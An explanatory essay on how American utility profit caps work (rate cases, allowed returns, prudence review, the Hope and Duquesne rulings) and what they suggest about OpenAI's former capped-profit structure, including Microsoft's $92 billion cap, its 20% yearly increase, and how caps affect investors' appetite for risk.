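# What regulated utility profit caps predict about capped-return AI developers

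## How regulators cap a utility's profit

A profit cap is a legal or contractual limit on what a company's owners may earn from it. American regulators have capped the profits of electricity, gas, water and telephone companies for more than a century, and for about sixty years economists have documented how those companies overspend or distort their accounts in response. From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a different kind of cap, which limited what its investors could take out and promised the surplus to a nonprofit. Whether the known faults of utility profit caps predict how an AI developer with capped returns would behave depends on which features of the utility system produce those faults, so this section first explains how that system works.

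### Natural monopoly

An electricity network is expensive to build but cheap to extend to one more house, so its average cost per unit falls as it sells more. A second network along the same streets would mostly duplicate the first. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when, as here, one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. An unregulated monopoly, however, charges more and sells less than would be best for society.

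The efficient price for a utility's service equals the cost of supplying one more unit, but at that price the company never recovers what it spent on the network, so it needs a subsidy (Netz 1998). If no government will pay one, the best remaining choice is a price equal to average cost, including a normal return to investors. Under rate-of-return regulation, the traditional American method, regulators try to find that price by examining the company's books.

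Most other countries historically dealt with the problem by having the government own the utility. The United States mostly left utilities in private hands and had state commissions set retail prices. Each commission has one to seven members, whom the governor usually appoints, though voters elect them in some states. Federal agencies do similar work for wholesale power and gas.

### The rate case

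A commission sets prices in a rate case, a proceeding much like a trial. The utility files the prices it wants, with written testimony and figures from a "test year", typically the latest year with complete data. About 30 to 90 days later, consumer groups, rivals and sometimes a state office that represents customers file their own testimony. Witnesses then face cross-examination, unless the parties settle first. The commission first decides how much money the utility needs in total, then how much of that sum households, shops and factories will each pay.

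The total goes by the name of the revenue requirement. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of utility commissioners, gives the standard formula, which in words is:

Revenue requirement = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the utility's invested capital on which the regulator lets it earn a return, and the allowed return is the yearly percentage it may earn on that base. Take a utility that spends $2.0 billion a year on fuel, wages and other running costs, writes off $0.4 billion of its plant as depreciation and pays $0.15 billion in taxes. Its rate base is $10 billion and its allowed return is 7%. Then:

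$2.0bn + $0.4bn + $0.15bn + (7% × $10bn) = $3.25bn

If the commission expects the utility to sell 25 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price comes to 13 cents.

Only the last term contains any profit. Customers repay running costs dollar for dollar, so if the utility cuts them by $100 million, its revenue requirement falls by $100 million at the next rate case and its return stays at $700 million. If it adds $1 billion to the rate base, its return rises by $70 million a year. The regulator has capped a percentage, and the dollar amount can grow for as long as the base does. (From this feature the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson derived their 1962 prediction that regulated companies would use too much capital.)

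The allowed profit therefore depends heavily on how the regulator values the base. Regulators usually value it at what the equipment originally cost, less accumulated depreciation. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), about a West Virginia gas company owned by Standard Oil, includes an example. The federal commission found that Hope's interstate plant had cost about $52.0 million, subtracted $22.3 million for depreciation and depletion, and added $4.1 million for working capital, unused acreage and planned additions. The resulting rate base was $33.7 million, and a 6.5% return on it came to $2.19 million a year.

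Hope wanted an 8% return on a base of $66 million, a figure it reached by estimating what the same property would cost to build new. The larger base was worth much more to Hope than the higher percentage. Applying Hope's percentage to the commission's base would have produced about $2.7 million a year, while applying the commission's percentage to Hope's base would have produced about $4.3 million.

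American electric and gas utilities requested $22.06 billion in rate increases in 2025, the most since Regulatory Research Associates began counting in the early 1980s (Lowrey, 2026). Commissions seldom grant the full amount. They approved on average 64% of the dollar value of requests over the last five years, up from 52% over the previous twenty (PowerLines, 2026).

### The cost of capital

The commission tries to set the allowed return at the utility's cost of capital, the return investors require to supply money, given the risk. The cost of debt is easy to find because loans and bonds carry a stated interest rate. Shareholders are promised no such rate, and they will buy the stock only if they expect to earn about what they could get elsewhere at similar risk. Nobody can observe that required return directly, so expert witnesses estimate it from stock prices and growth forecasts, and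 their estimates differ.

The commission then averages the two rates, weighting each by its share of the company's financing. The 7% in the example could come from half debt at 4.2% and half equity at 9.8%. That return on equity would be typical, since S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026) reports that commissions authorized an average of 9.84% for electric utilities in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025.

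Shareholders probably require a return below 9.84%. RMI's *Rebalancing “Return on Equity” to Accelerate an Affordable Clean Energy Future* proposes checking this by comparing a utility's share price with its book value. If investors need 8% and a utility earns 10% on its book equity, they will pay more than a dollar for each dollar of that equity. The twenty largest investor-owned utilities in RMI's sample traded at 1.81 times book value. With an expected return on book equity of 11.0%, buyers at that price get an earnings yield of about 6.1%, to which RMI adds about 1.8 points for growth. The implied required return is 7.9%, about three points below what the companies expected to earn.

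RMI campaigns for a cheaper energy transition and wants lower allowed returns, and its estimate depends on the growth assumption. But *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026), which uses a large database of rate cases, also found allowed returns on equity well above several benchmarks for the cost of capital. It estimates that the excess costs American consumers an average of $7 billion a year.

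The gap between a utility's allowed return and its cost of capital affects its behavior more than the level of the allowed return does. When the two are equal, a new power line earns the owners no more than they could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. When the allowed return is higher, they gain from every extra dollar added to the rate base.

### Regulatory lag and prudence review

Prices stay where the commission set them until the next rate case. Economists call this delay regulatory lag, and it makes the cap looser than the formula suggests. If the utility in the example cuts its running costs by $50 million the year after its case, it earns $750 million, or 7.5% on its base, and keeps the savings until the commission resets prices. If its costs overrun by $50 million, it earns 6.5%. The NARUC manual therefore describes the return as "authorized (not guaranteed)". The consultancy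 BAI's *Revenue Requirements* points out that the delay gives the company a reason to control costs, which the formula alone does not.

The lag favors the utility, which has a large say in when a case begins. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that companies time their filings strategically, so allowed returns follow rising capital costs more quickly than falling ones. Consumer groups and commission staff can also press for a hearing when earnings drift too far from the allowed level, but they have to notice the gap and make the case. Many states have shortened the lag with "riders", surcharges that let a utility recover a particular expense without a full rate case. NARUC acknowledges that a company certain of recovering an expense has less reason to hold it down.

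Regulators can also disallow imprudent investments. In a prudence review, the commission asks whether an investment was necessary for the service and cheaper than the alternatives, and it can keep the imprudent part out of customers' bills. Netz notes that even where a state approves capital budgets in advance, the utility has no assurance that the finished plant will enter the rate base. The most famous disallowances involved nuclear power stations, and commissions let several utilities go bankrupt over them. Kiefer (2026), in *We Energies customers face another rate hike*, reports a milder recent case in Wisconsin, where the commission granted We Energies a smaller increase than it had requested and limited its profits on cost overruns.

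Some states go further and let utilities charge customers only for plant that is "used and useful", even if the decision to build it was sensible. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Duquesne had spent about $35 million on its share of four nuclear plants that it and its partners canceled in 1980. An official inquiry found the decisions reasonable at every stage, but a Pennsylvania law kept the money out of customers' rates. The Court upheld the law, noting that the sum was about 1.9% of Duquesne's rate base and that losing it would cut the yearly allowance by 0.4%.

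In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court majority judged that prudence review was often no match for utilities that held all the relevant information. A commission sees mainly what the company files, and it has to work out, years later, what a careful manager would have built instead.

### What the utility gets in return

A utility that accepts a profit cap normally gets an exclusive territory in return, where no rival may string a second set of wires. It also normally has a legal duty to serve everyone there. Guthrie writes in *Regulating Infrastructure* that rate-of-return regulation normally came with protection from new competitors before the reforms of recent decades.

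A utility can also challenge its rates under the Constitution. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the government from taking private property without just compensation, and a price too low to compensate the owners amounts to a taking. For decades courts measured compensation by the "fair value" of the utility's property, a rule that dates from *Smyth v. Ames* in 1898. The rule was nearly unworkable because power plants rarely change hands, so they have no market price, and their value depends on the rates the regulator is trying to set.

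The rule also gave erratic results. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the example of a plant that cost $1 million to build and whose investors had been promised $90,000 a year. If the plant's value fell to $600,000 and comparable investments paid 6%, the utility could claim only $36,000 a year. If the value rose to $1.75 million and comparable investments paid 8%, it could claim $140,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1944 decision in *Hope* freed regulators from the rule. Under the standard that replaced it, the return to shareholders should be "commensurate with returns on investments in other enterprises having corresponding risks", and high enough for the company to keep its credit and attract new capital. Courts review the end result of a rate order and leave the method to the commission. The Court was interpreting the Natural Gas Act in *Hope*, but added that the Constitution requires no more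 than the Act does. In *Duquesne*, it applied the same approach as the constitutional test.

The standard protects a utility from confiscation but does not guarantee a profit. Hope had been earning at least $5.8 million a year from its interstate business, and the Court upheld an order that allowed it $2.19 million. Still, a legal monopoly with a right to a fair return is a safe investment. The *Duquesne* opinion describes utilities as "relatively immune to the usual market risks". This low risk is why investors accept an overall return of 7% from a utility when they would want far more from a new technology company.

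A company can also give up this protection. *Verizon* quotes a 1956 ruling that a utility may agree by contract to a price that yields less than a fair return, and that the commission need not relieve it of that agreement unless the price is low enough to harm the public. Investors who accept a cap by contract start in the same position, with no regulator obliged to raise the cap if it turns out to be too low.

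### Five things a cap can limit

Profit caps differ in what they measure, and the measure determines what a company can do to earn more without breaking the rule.

| What the cap limits | Usual form | What makes the permitted amount grow |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly return on capital | A percentage of the rate base each year | A larger rate base, or a higher allowed percentage |
| Profit margin | A percentage of revenue | More revenue, including revenue that only covers higher costs |
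| Dividend | A percentage of share capital, paid yearly | More share capital; profit kept inside the company escapes the limit |
| Price | A maximum price per unit, fixed for some years | No limit on profit, which grows with lower costs and higher sales |
| Lifetime payout | A multiple of the money an investor put in | More money put in, or a higher multiple |

A margin cap, which limits profit to a percentage of revenue, rewards higher costs most directly. American health insurers face a form of this cap. Under a 5% cap, a company with $1.0 billion in sales may keep $50 million in profit. If its costs rise and it can pass them on to customers, bringing sales to $1.2 billion, it may keep $60 million.

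How much a dividend cap allows depends on how the company counts its shares. Hope had about $28 million of stock outstanding, but it had issued $11 million of that to its owner as stock dividends, which brought in no new money. A 10% limit on dividends would have permitted $2.8 million a year if all of the stock counted, and $1.7 million if only the stock issued for cash or other assets did.

Price caps stand somewhat apart, because they leave profit free. Regulators adopted them partly as a remedy for the faults of the return cap.

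OpenAI used a lifetime cap, which, unlike the other kinds, limits an investor's total return over the life of the investment. An allowed return of 7% on $1 billion permits $70 million in profit every year for as long as the capital stays in the rate base. A lifetime cap of ten times the same $1 billion would permit $10 billion in total, whether the money arrives in one year or over fifty. Buying more computers or increasing expenses does not raise the limit for existing investors. Raising new money to pay for those computers does increase the total the company may pay out, because each new investor gets a new cap.

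## How OpenAI's profit cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. Its founding donors, including Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, pledged $1 billion. OpenAI says it received only about $130 million of that, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. The cost of its computers, meanwhile, rose into the tens of millions of dollars. Sam Altman, a co-founder who became chief executive in 2019, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (2021) that OpenAI had also sought public funding but found no interest.

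In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, a for-profit business controlled by its nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The structure was a hybrid of a nonprofit and an ordinary company. A nonprofit has no owners, so it cannot sell shares, while an ordinary company that sells shares gives its shareholders a claim on everything it earns.

### The 2019 partnership

The new business, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the profit. The nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. Each limited partner agreed in advance to a maximum payout. Anything above the maximums belonged to the nonprofit, which made it the residual claimant, the party that receives what is left after all other claims are paid.

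OpenAI's profit cap affected only how the company's earnings were divided. The company could still charge whatever its customers would pay and earn as much as it could. A utility commission, by contrast, limits a utility's profit by setting its prices, so a tighter cap means lower bills.

The nonprofit's board did roughly the job of a utility commission, although the nonprofit itself stood to receive the surplus. Investors had no seat on the board. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, such as payouts to investors and employees. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter, a public statement of its principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. The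 charter raised the possibility of merging with another developer to avoid a dangerous race, and OpenAI warned that investors might then receive nothing.

The board could not approve payouts on its own. Court filings examined by the technology news site GeekWire include an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, just before Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. Under the agreement, "major decisions", including payouts to partners and changes to the company's structure, needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so it could block a payout even if the directors without a stake voted for it.

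Investors could not demand payment by any particular date either. The Economist reported that OpenAI reserved the right to reinvest all of its profit until it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. The board would decide when OpenAI had built it. Microsoft's license covered only pre-AGI technology, so an investor's profit would have to come mainly from what OpenAI sold before it built AGI.

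### Why OpenAI wanted a cap

OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise money. It expected to spend billions on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and it wanted to offer recruits something like startup equity. Neither goal required a profit cap, since an ordinary company could have raised money and offered equity more easily.

Altman explained the cap to Klein mainly in terms of incentives. He was nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit", and thought that well-meaning people who try to push a number ever higher can end up doing strange things. He considered this especially dangerous with very powerful AI systems. He hoped that a company would stop chasing profit once its investors and employees could earn no more.

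The cap was also meant to share the proceeds. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, predicted that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*). Both arguments depend on OpenAI reaching the cap. Altman expected it to, and told Klein that a company with powerful AI would find the limit "somewhat trivial to hit".

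### A separate cap for each investor

OpenAI capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times the money they put in. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. Vinod Khosla, the founder of the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, told Fortune (2026) that the firm invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. At 100 times, its maximum return would have been $5 billion. That investment would buy 5% of the company, so even if later investors hadn't diluted the stake, OpenAI would have had to distribute $100 billion before Khosla Ventures reached its cap.

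Many writers have mistaken the 100x cap on OpenAI's earliest investors for a cap on all its investors. Jones's law review essay *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) applies it to Microsoft's $13 billion investment and concludes that Microsoft could expect up to $1.3 trillion. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), one of the hosts correctly introduces 100x as the limit for the earliest investors, but the discussion soon treats it as the limit for all of them. The guest, nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui, reasons that investors who object to such a cap must expect to make far more than a trillion dollars.

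According to its announcement, OpenAI negotiated a cap with each limited partner and expected later investors to accept lower multiples as the business became less risky. The multiples had fallen by 2021, when Altman told Klein that the 100x cap had come down with every fundraising and was in "single digits now". He was almost certainly describing the terms for new investors, since offering them a lower multiple did not require the first investors to give up theirs.

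The multiples fell because investors accept a lower maximum return when they are less likely to lose everything. Suppose an investor gives OpenAI a 5% chance of paying out the full cap and a 95% chance of paying nothing. With a cap of 100 times, the expected payout is five times the investment. With a cap of seven times, it is only 0.35 times, so nobody looking for a profit would invest. If the chance of success rises to 50%, the sevenfold cap gives an expected payout of 3.5 times the investment. Khosla told Fortune that he had sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy the deal looked, which suggests that he thought OpenAI's chance of success in 2019 was low.

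In a July 2019 email, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire read the email in court filings.

### The order of payment

A maximum says nothing about who gets paid first. For that, the best public account is Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, an article in Fortune based on OpenAI documents from around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. That investment brought Microsoft's total to $13 billion. OpenAI would then divide its profit in this order:

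1. The first investors recover the money they put in.
2. Microsoft receives 75% of the profit until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft receives 49% of the profit until it has made $92 billion. Over the same period the other investors and the employees together receive another 49%, until they have made about $150 billion.
4. When the investors and employees reach their caps, their shares pass to the nonprofit, which from then on receives all the profit.

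The two shares of 49% leave 2%, which presumably went to the nonprofit. Kahn does not say who would receive the other 25% while Microsoft was recovering its investment. The table below shows how much profit OpenAI would have had to distribute at each stage. It leaves out the first investors' original investment, which was small by comparison, and assumes that Microsoft's share would have passed to the nonprofit as soon as Microsoft reached its own cap.

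| Stage | Profit distributed | To Microsoft | To other investors and employees | To the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft recovers its investment | $17bn | $13bn | Unclear | Unclear |
| Until Microsoft reaches its cap | $188bn | $92bn | $92bn | $4bn |
| Until the others reach theirs | $118bn | None | $58bn | $60bn |
| Afterwards | No limit | None | None | Everything |

The nonprofit was last in line to be paid, so its share depended on how much profit OpenAI made. It would have received about $4 billion, or 2%, of the first $205 billion in profit. If OpenAI had distributed $1 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received about $740 billion. Brockman's prediction that nearly everything would go back to the world was accurate only if profits reached around $1 trillion or more.

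When Microsoft signed, OpenAI was far from reaching any of these stages. The documents Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million for 2022. The company forecast revenue of $1 billion for 2024 but gave no date for turning a profit.

Later evidence supports the $92 billion figure. It came up in May 2026 in federal court in Oakland, California, where a jury was hearing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that the figure appeared in Microsoft planning documents from early 2023. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures in testimony and added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

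Accounts differ on whether the $92 billion includes the return of Microsoft's $13 billion investment. Kahn describes it as profit, which would bring Microsoft's total receipts to $105 billion, about eight times its investment. California Insider, reporting on a Microsoft memo shown at the trial, describes it as the overall return, which would be about seven times the investment. Both multiples fit Altman's "single digits", and both totals are less than a tenth of the $1.3 trillion that Jones calculated.

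Microsoft's cap and the other group's cap total about $242 billion. Mowshowitz cites a higher estimate, about $272 billion, by the financial columnist Matt Levine.

### The 20% yearly increase

OpenAI's 2019 announcement described caps as fixed multiples. In November 2023 The Economist reported in passing that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. The article named no source and gave no reason for the change.

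The trial confirmed this for Microsoft. In the January 2023 memo, Microsoft's executives told their board that the company had a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion. California Insider reports that this amount would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years.

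Leaving inflation aside, compounding would raise the $92 billion cap to $191 billion after four increases and $570 billion after ten. The first increase alone adds $18.4 billion. With a 49% share, Microsoft would receive that much in a year only if OpenAI distributed more than $37 billion in profit. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025, before any costs, was a little over $20 billion, so it could not have paid Microsoft as fast as the cap was rising.

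Investors had a good reason to want the increase. A fixed multiple is worth less the longer the money takes to arrive. Seven times the investment is a return of about 21% a year if OpenAI pays it after ten years, but only about 10% a year after twenty. Since OpenAI could reinvest its profit for as long as it liked, investors bore the whole cost of delay. With the cap rising by 20% a year, the maximum return stays above 20% a year however long they wait.

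The change also made OpenAI's cap more like a utility's, because Microsoft's maximum would now grow with time. It would grow much faster than the roughly 7% a year that a utility might earn, but it still would not grow when OpenAI bought more computers.

It is less certain whether everyone's cap rose this way. The memo covers only Microsoft. For Khosla Ventures, the later venture investors and the employees, the only evidence is a clause in The Economist that describes the increase as a general rule and applies it to the 100x cap. It is also unclear whether the 20% would apply to the whole target or only to the part that OpenAI had not yet paid, which would have mattered once payments began.

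In his 2021 interview with Klein, Altman said that OpenAI had already decided what would happen once investors reached their profit caps, and that "the ink is dry on that". Within two years, the company had agreed to terms under which its largest investor's cap would keep changing. OpenAI had allowed for such changes in its 2019 announcement, which warned that it might update the structure as the world changed.

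### What employees received

OpenAI's employees were also limited partners with capped returns. Jones notes that instead of the stock or options a startup normally offers, they received what the company called profit participation units. Each unit gave its holder a right to part of OpenAI's future profit. OpenAI announced no limit on salaries.

It is unclear how OpenAI set an employee's cap. An investor's cap is a multiple of the money invested, but an employee who receives units as pay has invested no money, so the multiple needs some other base, such as the value of the units on the day OpenAI granted them. The documents that Kahn saw group employees with venture investors under the $150 billion maximum, so they do not show how the employee cap was set.

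Employees could sometimes sell their units to investors before OpenAI made a profit. Kahn reports that a sale of existing stakes in 2021 valued the company at about $14 billion and brought in the investment firms Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Andreessen Horowitz. Victor and Woo report in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that investors bought employees' units in another sale, completed in 2023, at a price that implied a valuation of roughly $27 billion. Because the buyers supplied the money, staff could become rich while OpenAI was still losing money and had paid out nothing under the cap. The cap presumably still held down the price, because a sensible buyer would not pay more for a unit than the most that unit could return.

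### The end of the cap

OpenAI dropped the caps on October 28, 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to the surplus and holds ordinary stock. OpenAI says all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value.

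No leading AI developer appears to cap its investors' returns today. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, and instead of a cap it has a trust that elects most of its board, according to its October 2026 filing to go public.

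## When a cap changes what a company does

OpenAI dropped its profit caps before any investor had reached one. But a cap can change decisions years before any investor reaches it, because investors care about what they expect to receive. A cap is binding if it reduces what investors receive or expect to receive, which depends mostly on how the cap compares with the profit the company is likely to make.

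### Yearly and lifetime caps

A utility's profits are usually fairly close to its cap, because it can ask for higher prices when they fall well short. The cap also applies separately to each year, so managers face much the same incentives in year thirty as in year one.

A company with a lifetime cap may spend decades far below it, and no regulator will raise its prices to help it reach the cap. An investor who has received the maximum has no further claim on the company's profits.

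The two kinds of cap also let investors earn very different amounts. A utility that pays a 7% cash return every year needs about 14 years to pay investors as much as they put in, and about 143 years to pay them ten times that.

### Below, near and above the cap

Under a lifetime cap, an investor receives:

Payout = the smaller of (s × P) and (m × I)

An investor puts in I dollars for a share s of the company's profit and can receive at most m times that investment. The investor reaches this cap when P, the total profit the company distributes over its life, equals m × I ÷ s. For example, an investor who puts in $10 million for 5% of the profit, with a cap of ten times, can receive at most $100 million, and reaches that cap once the company has distributed $2 billion in profit.

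| Lifetime profit | 5% share | Investor receives | Gain from another $100m in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | $25m | $25m | $5m |
| $1.9bn | $95m | $95m | $5m |
| $2.0bn | $100m | $100m | Nothing |
| $4.0bn | $200m | $100m | Nothing |

An investor whose returns are far below the cap has the same incentive to seek profit as any other shareholder. Microsoft behaved this way toward OpenAI. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire, Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders needed to see that figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion more. In January 2023, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and said sooner was best. OpenAI had expected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022, so Microsoft had no reason to worry about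 reaching a cap.

Near the cap, the effect depends on how uncertain profits are. Suppose the company in the table is equally likely to make $1.5 billion or $2.5 billion. The investor receives $75 million in the first case and $100 million in the second, an average of $87.5 million, compared with $100 million without a cap. Another $100 million in profit raises the investor's payout only in the first case, so it adds an average of $2.5 million instead of $5 million.

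Above the cap, neither additional profit nor a moderate drop in profit changes what the investor receives. Profit could fall from $4 billion to $2 billion and the investor would still receive $100 million.

OpenAI's investors had separate caps and would not all have reached them at the same time. An investor who had received the maximum would have gained nothing from further growth, while others would still have needed it to reach their caps.

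David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, estimated that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone in full (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). That included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, 100 times the value assigned to the intellectual property it had contributed. Kahn's figures imply a higher total of about $323 billion, mainly because in them the nonprofit starts collecting Microsoft's share before the other investors have been paid in full.

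### Multiples as yearly returns

To compare a lifetime cap with a utility's allowed return, one has to convert the multiple into a yearly rate. If the company pays the whole cap after T years, then:

Yearly return = m^(1/T) − 1

A cap of 100 times the original investment equals a return of about 58% a year over ten years. A $92 billion return on Microsoft's $13 billion investment is about 7.1 times, or 22% a year over the same period.

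| Cap | Payment after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 151% a year | 58% a year | 26% a year |
| 10 times | 58% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |
| 7.1 times | 48% a year | 22% a year | 10% a year |

These rates are only approximate for Microsoft, which invested in stages and would have received its money over several years.

A utility shareholder who earned the 9.84% a year that commissions now typically authorize, and reinvested all of it, would have about 2.6 times the original investment after ten years. A fixed cap of 7.1 times Microsoft's investment would have allowed a far higher return if OpenAI paid it in full within a decade. If payment took twenty years, the same cap would have limited Microsoft to roughly the annual return an American electric utility may earn, on a much riskier investment.

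### How high a cap can be before it stops mattering

In 2019, many people thought OpenAI's cap of 100 times an investment would never limit anyone's returns. An Observer article quoted in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) said the cap was so high that it "might as well not exist". TechCrunch suggested that 10 or 20 times might have been enough. The AI researcher Alex Irpan was less dismissive in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, written the day after the announcement. He compared 100 times to the return from investing early in a really good startup, though not one of the most successful ever.

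Very few investments do that well. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Seth Levine, 2014) presents data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings. About 65% returned less than the money invested, and only 4% returned ten times that amount or more. Levine's 2019 update, *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, found almost the same pattern in the following years. Even at the best venture funds, the investments that returned more than ten times averaged a little under 70 times, according to *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, from the venture firm a16z.

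But a cap that affects very few investments can take a large part of the money. CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) describes a stylized portfolio of 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, twenty-five return 1.8 times the investment, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. These add up to $217 million, although the article gives the total as $260 million. The next table shows the effect of giving every company in the portfolio the same cap.

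| Cap on every investment | Investments affected | Total proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0 | $217m |
| 20 times | 1 | $187m |
| 10 times | 5 | $145m |
| 3 times | 15 | $90m |

A cap of ten times the amount invested affects only five investments, but it removes a third of the proceeds. With a cap of three times, the portfolio loses money, even though 85 of the 100 investments pay what they would have paid without a cap.

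The main argument for a high cap is that the few big successes have to pay for all the failures. OpenAI defended its cap of 100 times the investment on these grounds, calling it "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Suppose an investor wants an average return of 15% a year, which is about four times the money over ten years, and OpenAI will either pay the full cap after ten years or pay nothing. With a cap of 100 times, the investment is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 4%. The chance has to be at least 20% with a cap of 20 times, and at least 40% with a cap of ten times.

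OpenAI in 2019 was a laboratory of about 100 people that did not plan to focus on commercial products. An investor could reasonably have put its chance of success well below 40%, so a cap at TechCrunch's lower figure might have raised little money. A cap of 20 times is harder to rule out, because Vinod Khosla may well have thought the odds were better than one in five. He told his own investors that the deal looked foolhardy, but he also said that his $50 million was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI's original VC bet*).

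Utility regulators face the same problem when a company builds something risky. Suppose a broadband network has even odds of earning 12% a year if customers sign up and 2% if they don't. Its average return is 7%, equal to the cost of capital. If the regulator cuts the return to 7% once the network succeeds, the average falls to 4.5%, and no sensible investor would have funded it.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, let the network company Openreach earn more than its cost of capital on superfast broadband because the investment had been risky. Ofcom calls this principle the "fair bet". *Compensation for asymmetric type 2 risks* (2019), which the consultancy Oxera prepared for the New Zealand network company Chorus, argues that investors should be able to earn the cost of capital on average, so returns must exceed that cost when an investment does well. Oxera made the same case for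 Openreach, and both clients stood to gain from it, but the arithmetic is sound.

OpenAI then grew so much that even the cap of 100 times would probably have limited investors' returns. Khosla Ventures could have received at most $5 billion. A 3.2% stake was worth that much when investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and a 0.6% stake was worth that much at the $852 billion valuation that Luciano-Adams reports for May 2026. Khosla Ventures had bought 5%, so later investors would have had to dilute its stake by almost nine-tenths to keep its value below the cap at the later valuation.

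Microsoft's cap was also low by then: OpenAI valued Microsoft's new, uncapped stake at about $135 billion in October 2025, well above the original cap of $92 billion. The comparison is rough because Microsoft negotiated the size of that stake as part of the deal that ended the caps.

### Appetite for risk

A cap limits an investor's gains but not their losses, so it makes gambles less attractive. Suppose an investor can receive at most $100 million. The company can choose a safe plan that is certain to pay the investor $100 million, or a risky plan with an even chance of paying $300 million before the cap or nothing. An investor without a cap would prefer the risky plan, and the capped investor would prefer the safe one. The table compares this choice with the same choice at a tenth of the size.

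| Plan | Average payout without a cap | Average payout with a $100m cap |
|---|---|---|
| A sure $100m | $100m | $100m |
| An even chance of $300m or nothing | $150m | $50m |
| A sure $10m | $10m | $10m |
| An even chance of $30m or nothing | $15m | $15m |

When the amounts are far below the cap, the two investors choose alike.

Whether a cap affects a company's choices depends on how much its plans could earn, so a cap can matter even to a company that is losing money today if the best outcomes of those plans are far above the cap. For example, an AI developer might have to choose between building a steady business that would earn $200 billion over its lifetime and spending everything on a research program with a 20% chance of earning $5 trillion and an 80% chance of earning nothing. The research program earns $1 trillion on average, so uncapped shareholders who cared only about the average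 would choose it.

Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, this developer's investors and employees could receive about $269 billion in total. The research program would be worth about $54 billion to them on average, and the steady business about $196 billion, so they would choose the steady business even if the company had never made a profit. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that profits above $1 trillion make up most of OpenAI's expected profit. If so, the cap could have affected its investors' preferences from the start.

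The nonprofit had the opposite financial interest. It would receive about $4 billion from the steady business, but the research program would give it a 20% chance of roughly $4.7 trillion, or nearly $950 billion on average. Lenders and shareholders have a similar conflict in an ordinary company with large debts. Lenders can receive no more than they are owed, so they prefer safe plans, while shareholders keep whatever is left and may prefer to gamble.

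OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to the profits above the investors' cap, and it also controlled the company. Its board therefore had more financial reason to take risks than the investors did. But the board's legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, and a financially risky plan isn't necessarily dangerous to the public.

### A cap that grows by 20% a year

Ignoring inflation, Microsoft's $92 billion cap would have reached about $229 billion after five of its yearly increases. This figure is only an illustration, because the exact base of the increase is not public.

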